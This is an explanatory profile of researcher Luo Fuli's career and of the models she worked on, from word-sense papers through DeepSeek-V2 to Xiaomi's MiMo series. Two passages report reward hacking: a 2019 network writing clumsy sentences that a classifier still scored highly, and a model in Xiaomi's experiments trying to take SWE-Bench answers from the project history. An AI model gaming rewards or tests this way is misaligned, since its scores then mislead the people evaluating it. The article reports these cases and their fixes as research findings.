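# The career of Luo Fuli from Peking University to DeepSeek and Xiaomi

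## Studies in Beijing and early research on language, to 2019

Luo Fuli (罗福莉, born 1995) is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher who leads MiMo, the large-model team of Xiaomi, a maker of phones, home electronics and cars. She previously worked at Alibaba, the hedge fund High-Flyer and DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Journalists follow her because she went from master's student to head of a large company's model team in about six years, and because she talks publicly about where AI is heading.

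Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the development of computer systems that analyse and produce human language. Large language models now dominate the field. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". By adding one token after another, a model can write a letter, answer a question or produce a computer program.

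Training begins with pre-training, the broadest stage, in which a model learns from large collections of general data. Post-training then shapes the model for tasks such as following instructions, reasoning and using tools. Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries different actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earned a higher reward. Luo was already using RL in 2019, on networks that are tiny by today's standards.

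A mixture of experts (MoE) is a design that reduces the cost of a large model by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters a company has published for others to download and run. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools and software. Luo uses "self-evolution" (自进化) for AI that improves AI, which is close to what others call recursive self-improvement. MiMo is the name of both Xiaomi's family of models and the team.

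### Two universities

Luo comes from Yibin, a city in Sichuan, and earned her first degree in computer science at Beijing Normal University. Hung and Hieu (2025), in *Who is Luo Fuli, the 30-year-old ‘AI genius girl’ behind DeepSeek’s success?*, report that she found the subject difficult at first but graduated with top honours. In Peking University's alumni profile, *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch* (2026), she rejects the "genius" label and credits curiosity, solid execution and some stubbornness. The profile describes an ordinary upbringing in a small city and parents with a liberal view of education.

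She then took a master's degree in computational linguistics at Peking University. The alumni profile places her in the School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science but gives no dates. *Incorporating Glosses into Neural Word Sense Disambiguation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2018) lists her affiliation as the school's Key Laboratory of Computational Linguistics, so she was there by May 2018. Hung and Hieu instead name the university's Institute of Computational Linguistics. The two accounts are compatible because the institute is within the university's information science school, according to an interview with the institute's deputy director (Wang, 2020, *从感知智能跃升到认知智能*).

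It is less clear who supervised her. The 2018 paper lists Baobao Chang and Zhifang Sui as contact authors, and a Peking University list of student projects places Sui at the institute. Either could have been her supervisor, but the paper, the project list and the alumni profile don't identify who was.

In the profile, she remembers students from the laboratory arguing in the hallways and then running back to test their theories, and a "golden corner" where the supervisor could not see their screens. When experiments failed and she felt stuck, she recalls, her supervisor cared more about the state of her research than about results, which impressed her in a place where publications often define success.

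### Which "bank" does a sentence mean?

Luo's first papers dealt with word sense disambiguation, the task of working out which meaning a word has in a given sentence. In "She sat on the bank and watched the boats," for example, "bank" has at least two possible meanings: a financial institution and the land beside a river. A human reader picks the land without noticing that there was a choice, but a program needs evidence, most of which is in the neighbouring words.

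One old approach uses dictionary definitions, or glosses. In 1986 Michael Lesk proposed comparing each gloss of the target word with the words around it in the text and choosing the sense with the most overlap. His example was telling a pine cone from an ice cream cone. This method is fragile because it counts only exact matches. "Boats" does not occur in "the sloping land beside a river", so it adds nothing to the overlap with that gloss. The rival approach uses no dictionary and trains systems on sentences in which people have marked the right sense. The best of these systems had a separate classifier for every ambiguous word, which scales badly. Neural networks could handle all words in one model, but they did not use the dictionary either.

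Luo and colleagues put the two together, and believed they were the first to feed glosses into a neural network for this task that learns all its parts jointly. One part of their network turns the words on either side of the target into a list of numbers, a context vector $c$. Another part does the same for each gloss, producing vectors $g_1, g_2$ and so on. The network then compares them. It starts with a "memory" $m^0 = c$ and gives each gloss a weight according to how well it matches:

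$$\alpha_i^k = \frac{\exp(g_i \cdot m^{k-1})}{\sum_j \exp(g_j \cdot m^{k-1})}$$

The dot product $g_i \cdot m^{k-1}$ is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the fraction turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The network uses these weights to average the glosses, updates the memory with the result and repeats the comparison. For the sentence about boats, the vector for the river gloss should be closer to the context even though the gloss and the sentence share no distinctive word. The final choice combines this gloss score with an ordinary score from the context alone, in a balance that the network learns separately for each word.

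The paper illustrates the repeated comparison with the sentence "He plays a pianist in the film". "Play" can mean taking part in a game, performing music or acting a role. The first pass rules out the game. "Pianist" still favours music, but later passes shift the weight to acting. The team also expanded each gloss with the glosses of broader and narrower terms from WordNet, a large English lexical database. For example, the gloss for the garden sense of "bed" gains those for "plot", "flowerbed" and "seedbed".

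They trained the network on SemCor, a collection with 226,036 hand-marked senses, and tested it on four standard English sets with 6,798 marked words. The best version reached an F1 score of 70.6 (F1 combines precision and recall, and equals accuracy if a system answers every case). Adding the dictionary glosses had raised the score by 2.2 points, from 68.4 to 70.6. The best system with a separate classifier per word was only 0.5 points behind, at 70.1, and guessing each word's most frequent sense scored 65.5. Rereading added little, since the network scored 70.3 with one pass and 70.6 with three. They attributed this to most words usually appearing in their main sense, where a single pass is enough.

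Her second paper of 2018 appeared at the conference EMNLP. It describes a network that uses the gloss to highlight the important words of the sentence and the sentence to highlight the key words of the gloss, according to the abstract on *Fuli Luo*, her author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's main online archive.

*Language Modelling Makes Sense* (2019) and *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders* (2020) cite both papers, and the latter also builds on glosses. The idea still has some use, even though general models now handle most such sentences. In *Chinese Character- and Word-Based Retrieval Augmented Generation and Application*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave large language models entries from a Chinese lexical resource and found that the models disambiguated words more accurately.

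### Rewriting a sentence for a reward

In 2019 Luo's own papers moved from choosing a word's meaning to generating text. Xu Sun and Pengcheng Yang, who had not worked on the 2018 papers, co-wrote all four of her first-author papers that year, which suggests that the new group may have had something to do with the new subject. One of the four, Pun-GAN, still deals with word meanings, since it trains a network to write puns, which are sentences that support two senses of a word at once.

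The best documented of the four came out of a collaboration with WeChat AI, a research group at the internet company Tencent. In *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) set out to change the style of a sentence while keeping its content, for example by turning a negative restaurant review into a positive one. Reviews of both kinds are plentiful, but hardly anyone writes a negative and a positive version of the same review, so there are no matched pairs to learn from.

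Earlier systems mostly tried to strip the style out of a sentence and then add a new one. Systems that compressed the sentence into a supposedly neutral vector could lose its subject and turn "The food is delicious" into "The movie is bad". Systems that deleted emotional words failed on sentences that had none, such as a complaint that a free dessert was the only thing on offer.

Luo and colleagues skipped the separation and trained two networks, one for each direction, to check each other. The forward network rewrites a negative sentence $x$ as a positive sentence $y'$. A classifier estimates the probability that $y'$ really is positive, which gives a style reward $R_s$. The backward network supplies a content reward $R_c$, the probability it assigns to recovering the original $x$ from $y'$. If the rewrite has turned the food into a movie, that probability drops. The two rewards combine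 as

$$R = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{R_c R_s}{\beta^2 R_c + R_s}$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so a perfect style score cannot make up for lost content. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.5$, content weighs four times as much as style. The networks then swap roles and start from a positive sentence.

The team used reinforcement learning (RL) because the sentence in the middle of the loop consists of separate words, and the usual method of tracing an error back works only through smooth functions. RL only requires sampling some rewrites, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely. It needs a decent starting point, so the team first trained both networks on crude sentence pairs from a simple template system. During RL, the networks also produced new training pairs for each other, at first at every step and then less and less often, but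 always at least once every hundred steps.

The team tested the system on Yelp restaurant reviews and on GYAFC, a collection of informal and formal sentences from Yahoo Answers. To assess content, they used BLEU, which scores overlap with human-written versions from 0 to 100, and paid crowdworkers to write three extra versions of every Yelp test sentence. The system scored 55.2 on Yelp, compared with a previous best of 45.5, and 41.9 on GYAFC, compared with 35.2. To assess style, they used an automatic classifier, which accepted 85.6% of the system's Yelp rewrites. Some older systems scored above 95%, but this measure deserves little trust because the classifier accepted only 74% of the human-written versions.

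Human judgement is the better guide here. Three annotators, who did not know which system had written each rewrite, rated style, content and fluency from 1 to 5. A rewrite counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all three. On Yelp, 54% of the new system's rewrites succeeded, against 40% for the strongest rival. On GYAFC, the figures were 28% and 21%. The new system was a clear advance, though it still failed on nearly half of the rewrites for Yelp, the easier task.

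The failure of training with reward alone is probably the most interesting result today. Without the practice pairs, style ratings rose, but fluency fell and the success rate on Yelp dropped to 43%. The network might turn a complaint about "really slow and lazy service" into "really great and great service", which is poor English but scores well with the classifier and keeps most of the original words. Researchers now call this reward hacking, and it remains a central problem in training large models with RL.

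Two more first-author papers of 2019 made the intensity of sentiment adjustable, instead of only switching it between negative and positive. In the first, on fine-grained sentiment transfer, a user gives a number for the intensity, and the network rewrites a sentence to match. According to the abstract on *Fuli Luo*, a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that peaks at the target value, feeds the number into the part of the network that writes the words. Training again uses a loop of rewards instead of matched pairs. The other paper applies the same technique to the endings of short stories.

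Large language models can now do these tasks without a specially built network. A user can, for example, ask a chatbot to make a review slightly less angry. Control over the degree of a style is still a research topic, however. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) cites Luo's dual-learning paper alongside methods that prompt a language model.

### The eight papers at ACL 2019

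Press profiles often sum up these years by saying only that Luo had eight papers at the 2019 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading international conference in the field. (Hung and Hieu wrongly call it "China's ACL conference".) The number is correct, as *Fuli Luo* lists eight papers in the proceedings of that meeting. Luo is first author of two, on fine-grained sentiment transfer and on story endings. She is second author of three, on bilingual word lists, the labelling of texts and descriptions written from tables of facts, and third author of three, on essay writing, automatic comments on articles and style transfer. The dual-learning paper and Pun-GAN appeared at other conferences and are not among the eight.

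Having eight papers accepted at one such meeting is remarkable for a master's student, but they came from a busy group. Pengcheng Yang and Xu Sun are each on seven of the eight, and Yang is first author of four. An author list doesn't show how much work each person did, especially the middle authors, and acceptance at a conference doesn't measure later influence. The two first-author papers are the strongest evidence of Luo's own ability. She explained that the submissions were the product of nearly a year's work, perhaps with some luck, according to a Chinese news post quoted in Tech Buzz China's *LUO Fuli (罗福莉)* (2026).

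## Work at Alibaba, High-Flyer and DeepSeek, 2019 to 2024

After her master's degree, Luo joined DAMO Academy, the research division of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, reportedly through Ali Star, a recruitment scheme for top graduates. There she moved from the single-task networks of her student work to pre-trained models, which can be used for many tasks. Her best documented work there is VECO, a model that covers fifty languages.

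### VECO

Many language tasks have plenty of labelled examples in English but few or none in other languages. Developers can train a multilingual model on the English examples and then use it in another language, such as Thai. This only works if the model has learned which words and sentences correspond across languages.

In 2020, researchers usually pre-trained such a model by hiding some of the words in a text and having it predict them. To connect two languages, they gave it a sentence together with its translation, hoping it would use one to fill the gaps in the other. *VECO* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that two leading models, XLM and XLM-R, made little use of the translation. Given "Take a seat and have a rest" and its Chinese equivalent, both models interpreted the English words almost entirely through other English words.

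The cause lies in attention, the mechanism that lets a network use other words when it interprets a given word. For each word, the network computes a vector called a query and compares it with a "key" vector for every word it can use. It then mixes those words' "value" vectors in proportion to how well their keys match the query. (Luo's 2018 network weighted dictionary glosses in much the same way.) In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same input, so the network can work without using the translation. VECO adds a cross-attention module to each layer, which takes the queries from one sentence and the keys and values from the other, so that an English query can be matched only with Chinese words.

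During training, the model sees a pair of sentences $x$ and $y$ in versions with hidden words, $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$. It has to recover the missing words of each sentence twice, and the training procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(x\mid\hat{x}) - \log P(x\mid\hat{x},\hat{y}) - \log P(y\mid\hat{y}) - \log P(y\mid\hat{x},\hat{y})$$

Each term shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right words. For $P(x\mid\hat{x})$ and $P(y\mid\hat{y})$, the cross-attention module is off, and the model can use only the sentence's own context. For the other two terms, the module is on, and the model can also use the partner sentence. The model therefore learns to work with and without the module.

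This is why one model can serve both understanding and generation. Tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another need only an encoder, the part of a network that reads, so developers can leave out the cross-attention module, or keep it if they have a translation of the input. Machine translation also needs a decoder, which writes the output word by word and uses cross-attention to look back at the source sentence. VECO learns this connection during pre-training, whereas models like XLM must learn it from scratch afterwards.

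The team started from XLM-R's parameters and trained a 662-million-parameter model on 64 graphics processors (GPUs), using 1.36 terabytes of ordinary text and 6.4 billion pairs of translated sentences. They tested it on XTREME, a set of nine understanding tasks in 40 languages. With only English training examples, VECO averaged 73.1 points and XLM-R 68.1. About four fifths of that gain came from two tasks that required finding a sentence's translation in a large collection. On sentence inference, VECO was only 0.7 points ahead. With machine-translated training examples and the module plugged in, VECO scored 81.0, against 77.0 for the strongest competing model. It led the public ranking when the team submitted the paper.

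In translation, VECO scored 44.5 BLEU from English to French and 31.7 from English to German. A network of the same size that started from random parameters scored 42.9 and 28.7. VECO had been trained on far more translated text, so the team also trained the other network on VECO's German-English data, which raised its German score to 30.6. By this test, nearly two thirds of the German gain came from the data and the rest from the design. When small versions of VECO and two rivals were trained from scratch on identical data, VECO's design gave it higher scores in both sentence inference and translation.

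Press accounts usually credit Luo with leading the project. The paper partly supports this, as she is the first of eight authors, but a note credits her and Wei Wang equally.

### AliceMind

Alibaba released AliceMind in March 2021 as a public collection of pre-trained models and related techniques. Alibaba (2021) lists StructBERT for understanding text, PALM for generating it, StructVBERT for combining images and text, and VECO for work across languages, among others, though some profiles treat AliceMind as a single language model. The VECO paper, which ACL accepted in May 2021, links to the AliceMind repository for its code and trained model. Alibaba later built VECO 2.0, which also matches individual words with their synonyms in the other language and again topped the XTREME ranking.

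Accounts of Luo's role in AliceMind differ. Bao Nhien (2025) writes in *Chinese ‘AI genius girl’ Luo Fuli asks media for peace* that she was in charge of the whole project and that VECO was one of its eight core models. Asia Business Daily reports that she led some of its projects. A career summary from September 2026, 华尔街见闻's *“AI才女”罗福莉直播展示“钞能力”*, credits her with pushing forward its open-source release, while 凤凰网's *31岁罗福莉入职小米仅10个月 晋升22级触达职级天花板* (2026) credits her only with taking part. "In charge" is probably too strong for someone not long out of university, because the collection gathered models from several research papers, and at least one of these models, StructBERT, had appeared at a conference by 2020. It is more plausible that she built one of the models and helped open the collection to the public.

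### From a hedge fund to DeepSeek

In 2022 Luo left Alibaba for High-Flyer (幻方), a quantitative hedge fund, which uses mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. The newsletter ChinaTalk ranks it among China's top four such funds and gives its last valuation as $8 billion. High-Flyer had also bought around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Only large technology companies in China otherwise had that many, so High-Flyer was one of the few smaller firms with the hardware to train a large language model.

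*The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that in May 2023 the fund High-Flyer named its new, independent organisation for building AI models DeepSeek, and that the organisation aimed to create human-level AI. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, became DeepSeek's chief executive, and the fund provided all of its money.

This settles one disagreement about Luo's dates. Tech Buzz China says she joined both High-Flyer and DeepSeek in 2022, but DeepSeek did not yet exist under that name. Asia Business Daily says she joined the fund in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2023, which fits. Wenxuecity (2025) says she had spent the past two years there, which also fits if "two years" is approximate. She may have stayed in the same group while its name changed. Her work at the fund is poorly documented. 华尔街见闻 describes it only as "deep learning" and gives her title at DeepSeek as deep-learning researcher.

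### DeepSeek-V2

DeepSeek released the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Press profiles connect Luo with it more often than with any other model. (Bao Nhien places her work on it in "the following year" after her 2022 move, a year too early for the release.) DeepSeek-V2 was important mainly because it cut the cost of running a strong model to about 1 yuan per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance soon cut their own prices. Two design choices account for much of the saving.

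One is the mixture of experts (MoE). The usual type of language model, a Transformer, is a stack of layers with two parts each. Attention gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A dense model passes every token through the whole feed-forward network, while an MoE model replaces that network with sub-networks called experts and has a router that picks which of them each token uses.

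Luo co-authored *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the version of MoE that V2 uses. The paper identifies two weaknesses in earlier MoE models. With only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives tokens on very different subjects and cannot specialise. Every expert also needs some common knowledge, such as basic grammar, so the experts store duplicate copies of it.

Against the lack of specialisation, they cut each expert into several smaller ones and let the router choose correspondingly more of them, so that the amount of computation stays the same. The number of possible combinations rises enormously. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, but if each expert becomes four small ones, choosing 8 out of 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. Against the duplication, they set a few experts aside as shared experts, which process every token and can hold the common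 knowledge. If $u$ is the vector for a token and $F_i$ is expert $i$, the output of the layer is

$$h = u + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}} F_i(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} s_i\,F_i(u)$$

The score $s_i$ measures how well the token matches expert $i$, and the router chooses the experts with the highest scores.

If the router sends most tokens to a few experts early in training, only those experts improve, and the router then sends them even more. The team added a penalty for uneven use to prevent this. The penalty has to be mild, because a strong one would force tokens onto unsuitable experts and make the model worse.

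The most telling comparison was between an MoE model with 16 billion parameters and DeepSeek 7B, a dense model trained on the same two trillion tokens. The MoE model performed about as well with roughly 40% of the computation, but it needs more memory because the computer must hold all of its parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek 7B has.

DeepSeek-V2 applied the design on a much larger scale. It has 236 billion parameters and activates 21 billion of them, or about 9%, for each token.

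The other choice, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model is running. At every step of writing an answer, a model uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, which it stores in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. Attention has many "heads", parallel copies that can pick up different relations between words, and in the standard design each head stores its own keys and values. With long texts and many users, the cache can take up so much memory that it limits how many requests a chip can serve.

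Earlier methods shared keys and values across all attention heads (multi-query attention) or within groups of heads (grouped-query attention). Both save memory, but neither matches the standard design in quality, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

DeepSeek compressed the information instead. From each token's vector $h_t$ the model computes a much shorter vector $c_t$, and from this it can rebuild the keys and values for all the heads:

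$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{K} c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{V} c_t$$

The matrices $W$ are learned parameters. Because $k_t$ and $v_t$ can be recovered from $c_t$, only $c_t$ has to stay in the cache. However, models of this kind mark a token's position by rotating its key, and this rotation does not combine well with the compression. The model therefore keeps a small extra key for the position, which all heads share.

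According to the review, latent attention performs better than standard attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the company, claims only comparable performance. That would still mean latent attention saves memory with almost no loss in performance.

DeepSeek measured the combined savings against DeepSeek 67B, its previous large model, which was dense. For the same amount of text, training V2 cost 42.5% less. The cache was 93.3% smaller, and V2 could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. The training saving was smaller than the reduction in active parameters per token, which was more than two-thirds, probably partly because tokens have to travel between experts on different machines. DeepSeek's engineers put much work into this communication bottleneck for the next model.

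DeepSeek followed V2 with V3 in December 2024, the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and the V4 series in 2026. V3 kept the DeepSeekMoE design and latent attention, and it uses an even smaller share of its parameters per token, about 5.5% (37 billion of 671 billion).

### How much of DeepSeek's work was hers?

Tech Buzz China calls Luo a "core developer" of DeepSeek-V2, and Bao Nhien describes her as one of its key engineers. 凤凰网 says only that she took part in its development. The author lists of DeepSeek's papers are the best available check on her role, but an imprecise one.

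Luo's name is on all five of the papers most relevant here. The strongest evidence is *DeepSeekMoE*, from January 2024, which lists her fourteenth of 17 authors. Its author list is short and not alphabetical, and the paper introduced one of V2's two main ideas. Zhifang Sui of Peking University, a contact author of Luo's 2018 paper on word senses, is also on the list. *DeepSeek-Coder*, a paper from the same month on models for programming, lists Luo eleventh of 13. A late position usually means a smaller role or a supervising one, and neither paper indicates which applies to her.

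The V2 and V3 reports confirm that Luo worked on the models, but they don't show whether she was a core developer. Both list contributors alphabetically, and the lists are long. The V3 report names about 150 people under research and engineering alone, ordered by first name. An asterisk next to Luo's name in that report shows that she had left the team.

Luo's role in R1 is clearer, because its report separates a small group of core contributors from the other contributors and lists her among the others. She has said that she was only partly involved. She is also a co-author of the version that *Nature* published in September 2025 and featured on its cover. A year later, she wrote in an essay on X that the RL behind a new Xiaomi model had posed greater research and engineering challenges than R1, according to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). She was comparing her own team's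 model with one she had worked on but not led.

Some of her colleagues have received more specific credit. In *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, Palomar (2025) credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO, the RL method that DeepSeek used to train R1 and most of its other models. Palomar is a proud former supervisor, but his claim is about one identifiable idea. The profiles of Luo link her to whole models, never to a component, an experiment or a decision. The evidence supports only describing her as a contributor to DeepSeek-V2 and a co-author of the MoE design behind it. She may well have done more, since companies rarely publish who did what.

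The stronger claims spread after news of a large job offer from Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, made her famous in December 2024. A few weeks later, Wenxuecity took her as a sign that DeepSeek had no hidden star scientist and that its "big names" were young people like her. Luo disliked the attention and warned in a post on the messaging app WeChat, quoted by Bao Nhien, that the higher people raise an idol, the harder it falls.

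## The move to Xiaomi and the MiMo models, 2025 to 2026

Lei Jun's reported offer made Luo famous almost a year before she said she worked at Xiaomi. Wallstreetcn's *Post-95 "AI genius" Luo Fuli's debut* (2025) puts it at ten million yuan a year, about $1.4 million, while TMTPost's *Xiaomi Unveils Fast, Low-Cost AI Model* cites media reports of a package worth tens of millions. Both figures could be right if the larger one covers several years. Press accounts also disagree on when Lei made the offer, but the news spread in December 2024.

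The news brought Luo the label "AI genius girl". Bao Nhien reported that she asked the media to leave her in peace, and she later rejected the word "genius" in Peking University's alumni profile. TMTPost still called her a "Genius Girl" in a December 2025 headline.

### When did she join?

On 12 November 2025 Luo announced that she was working at Xiaomi MiMo. She didn't say when she had started, but author lists and affiliations narrow down the date.

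She had probably left DeepSeek by about the end of 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of that December has an asterisk next to her name, and a later company report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), uses the same mark for people who have left.

Xiaomi released its first MiMo model, MiMo-7B, on 30 April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Xiaomi MiMo*. The model's technical report, *MiMo* (2025), credits more than 60 people, but not Luo. The June 2025 report on MiMo-VL, a model for images and text, does not credit her either. She seems to have joined a team that already had working models, rather than founding it.

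The first clear link between Luo and the team dates from October 2025, when *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) listed her as an "Independent Researcher" alongside co-authors from Xiaomi. The current version gives her affiliation as Xiaomi. She and Zhifang Sui of Peking University are the corresponding authors, a role that usually goes to the people who direct the work.

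In November 2025 the team published MiMo-Embodied, a model for robots and self-driving cars, with Luo as team leader. She had officially joined less than ten days earlier, according to Wallstreetcn's *Luo Fuli's first Xiaomi achievement! Open-source embodied large model* (2025). Training a model and testing it on 29 benchmarks takes longer than that, so either she had worked with the team earlier or the paper credits her as its new head. The October paper makes some earlier work likely. Most likely, she was collaborating with Xiaomi by October 2025 and officially took up her post in November.

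### MiMo-V2-Flash

Luo first appeared in public for Xiaomi on 17 December 2025, when she presented MiMo-V2-Flash at a conference for the company's partners. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists her as a core contributor and as the only corresponding author. The model is a mixture of experts with 309 billion parameters and activates 15 billion of them for each token. Each expert layer has 256 experts and uses 8 at a time. Unlike the DeepSeekMoE design, which Luo had co-authored, the model has no shared experts.

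The team wanted a model that handles long texts with less computation and memory, because an agent accumulates a lot of text as it works. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. In V2-Flash, 39 of the 48 layers use only a "sliding window" of the most recent 128 tokens. The other nine use full attention and carry information over longer distances. For long texts, this cuts both the attention computation and the KV cache nearly sixfold. Most layers in Xiaomi's design save memory by storing fewer tokens, while DeepSeek's latent attention does so by storing less about each token.

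Short windows had hurt earlier models. One possible reason is that attention weights normally have to add up to one, so a token must attend to something even if nothing in its window is relevant. The team borrowed a remedy from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It adds a learned number, the "sink", to the formula for the weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\exp(\text{sink}) + \sum_{j'} \exp(a_{ij'})}$$

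Here $a_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. If no match is strong, the sink absorbs most of the weight and token $i$ attends to very little.

The team tested this on dense models with 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a model with full attention in every layer scored 57.3. The windowed version scored 54.9 without the sink and 58.3 with it. Surprisingly, a window of 512 tokens was worse than one of 128. On MRCR, which tests retrieval from long conversations, the larger window scored 19.6 and the smaller one 34.4, compared with 32.5 for full attention. The team guesses that a very short window makes the windowed layers handle only local context and leave everything distant to the full-attention layers. They stress that this is an observation from one set of experiments.

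V2-Flash also has small extra blocks that predict the next few tokens. The main model checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake, which is faster than producing each token in a separate pass. With three blocks, the model produces up to 3.6 tokens per pass and generates text up to 2.6 times as fast. The gain is largest on predictable text, such as web page code, and smaller on difficult exam questions. At the launch, Luo said the model ran three times as fast as DeepSeek-V3.2 and cost less, according to TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025).

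### Learning from several teachers

Training a model to be better at one skill often makes it worse at another. Xiaomi's answer was to train a separate specialist for each area, mostly with reinforcement learning, and then have a single student learn from all of them. The student writes its own answers, and the specialist for that subject supplies feedback on every token $y_t$:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

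Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, which makes $A_t$ positive, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. The team combines this per-token signal with an ordinary reward, which arrives only at the end of an answer and doesn't indicate which step was wrong.

The abstract's claim that the student can "perfectly master" its teachers' expertise is too strong. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the student's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above its teacher's 93.9. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, its score rose from 67.8 to 73.4, close to its teacher's 74.2. But the student scored only 45.4 on a web-search test, against the teacher's 51.7, and its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

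The October paper that Luo co-directed solves a different problem in RL. For speed, developers use one software system to generate the answers and another to compute the updates. The two systems round numbers slightly differently. This hardly matters in a dense model, but in a mixture-of-experts model a tiny difference can make the router choose a different expert, and training then adjusts experts that had no part in the answer.

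Ma and colleagues measured this on an Alibaba model with 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two systems, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Their remedy is to record the choices made during generation and replay them in training. The weight of expert $i$ becomes

$$g_i = \frac{I_i \exp(s_i)}{\sum_j I_j \exp(s_j)}$$

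where $I_i$ is 1 if the generating system chose the expert and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the score from the training system. The router can still learn, because the scores are fresh, but the set of experts is fixed. This halved the measured gap between the two systems and brought it close to that of a dense model, while slowing training by only 3.45%. In one of the tests, standard training without the replay collapsed after 120 steps. Xiaomi used the method for V2-Flash and again for V2.6.

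### How good was V2-Flash?

According to Wallstreetcn, Luo said at the launch that V2-Flash beat DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model, on most benchmarks. Xiaomi's own results in the later *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* don't support this for DeepSeek. V2-Flash is ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 on seven of the 17 results, level on one and behind on nine. It is ahead of Kimi on nine of 16. In the report, Xiaomi claims only comparable performance on most reasoning tests. That is still a good result for a model with about half of DeepSeek's parameters and a third of Kimi's.

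In Xiaomi's own tests, the model did best at programming. It scored 73.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, just ahead of DeepSeek (73.1%) and Kimi (71.3%) and not far behind GPT-5 (74.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%). It was weak on factual knowledge. Before post-training, it scored 20.6 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 35.3 for the equivalent Kimi model. The team attributes this to the model's smaller size.

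The programming scores are also reliable only if the model can't look up the answers. The team found that the copies of software projects in SWE-Bench still contained later changes, including the correct solutions. During RL, a model could earn its reward by finding the answer in the project's history, and an Alibaba model tried this in one of Xiaomi's experiments. Luo had seen a harmless form of this reward hacking in 2019, when her network wrote clumsy sentences that the classifier scored highly. Xiaomi removed the later changes and reports that V2-Flash doesn't look up answers this way.

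### From V2-Pro to V2.6

In March 2026 Xiaomi added V2-Pro, V2-Omni and V2-TTS, which turns text into speech. V2.5 followed on 22 April. Its largest version, V2.5-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, activates 42 billion and accepts up to a million tokens of text, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. Its MIT licence lets anyone run the model commercially or train it further without asking Xiaomi. Xiaomi reported that V2.5-Pro outperformed DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several benchmarks.

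After V2.5, the team spent nearly six months studying how far RL could scale, Luo said in September. It then streamed the RL training of two unreleased models on a public web page. TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) describes a dashboard showing rewards, timings, running costs and coding scores taken directly from the training logs. Companies normally publish only a finished model and selected results, so outsiders rarely get to watch a large run before its outcome is known.

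Xiaomi released the two models on 22 September. V2.6-Pro has the same parameter counts as V2.5-Pro, and V2.6-Flash is about the size of V2-Flash. Both also handle images, video and sound.

At each step of RL, the model receives 1,568 tasks and makes 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 in all. Training then makes the better attempts in each group of 16 more likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, and the system drops the task. A clumsy program and a good one can both pass a set of tests, so the technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a second layer of grading, in which an AI agent compares the successful attempts with each other and training favours accurate, short solutions. The team also froze the routers during RL to keep training stable.

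Each attempt averages more than 100,000 tokens because the model works through long tasks with tools. Even so, Pro and Flash both finished 30 steps of reinforcement learning in less than six days, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). This training cost about $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Nearly 13% of the Pro budget went to grading, and the rest was split almost equally between generating attempts and updating the model. These sums exclude pre-training, which used 30 trillion tokens for Pro and 48 trillion for Flash.

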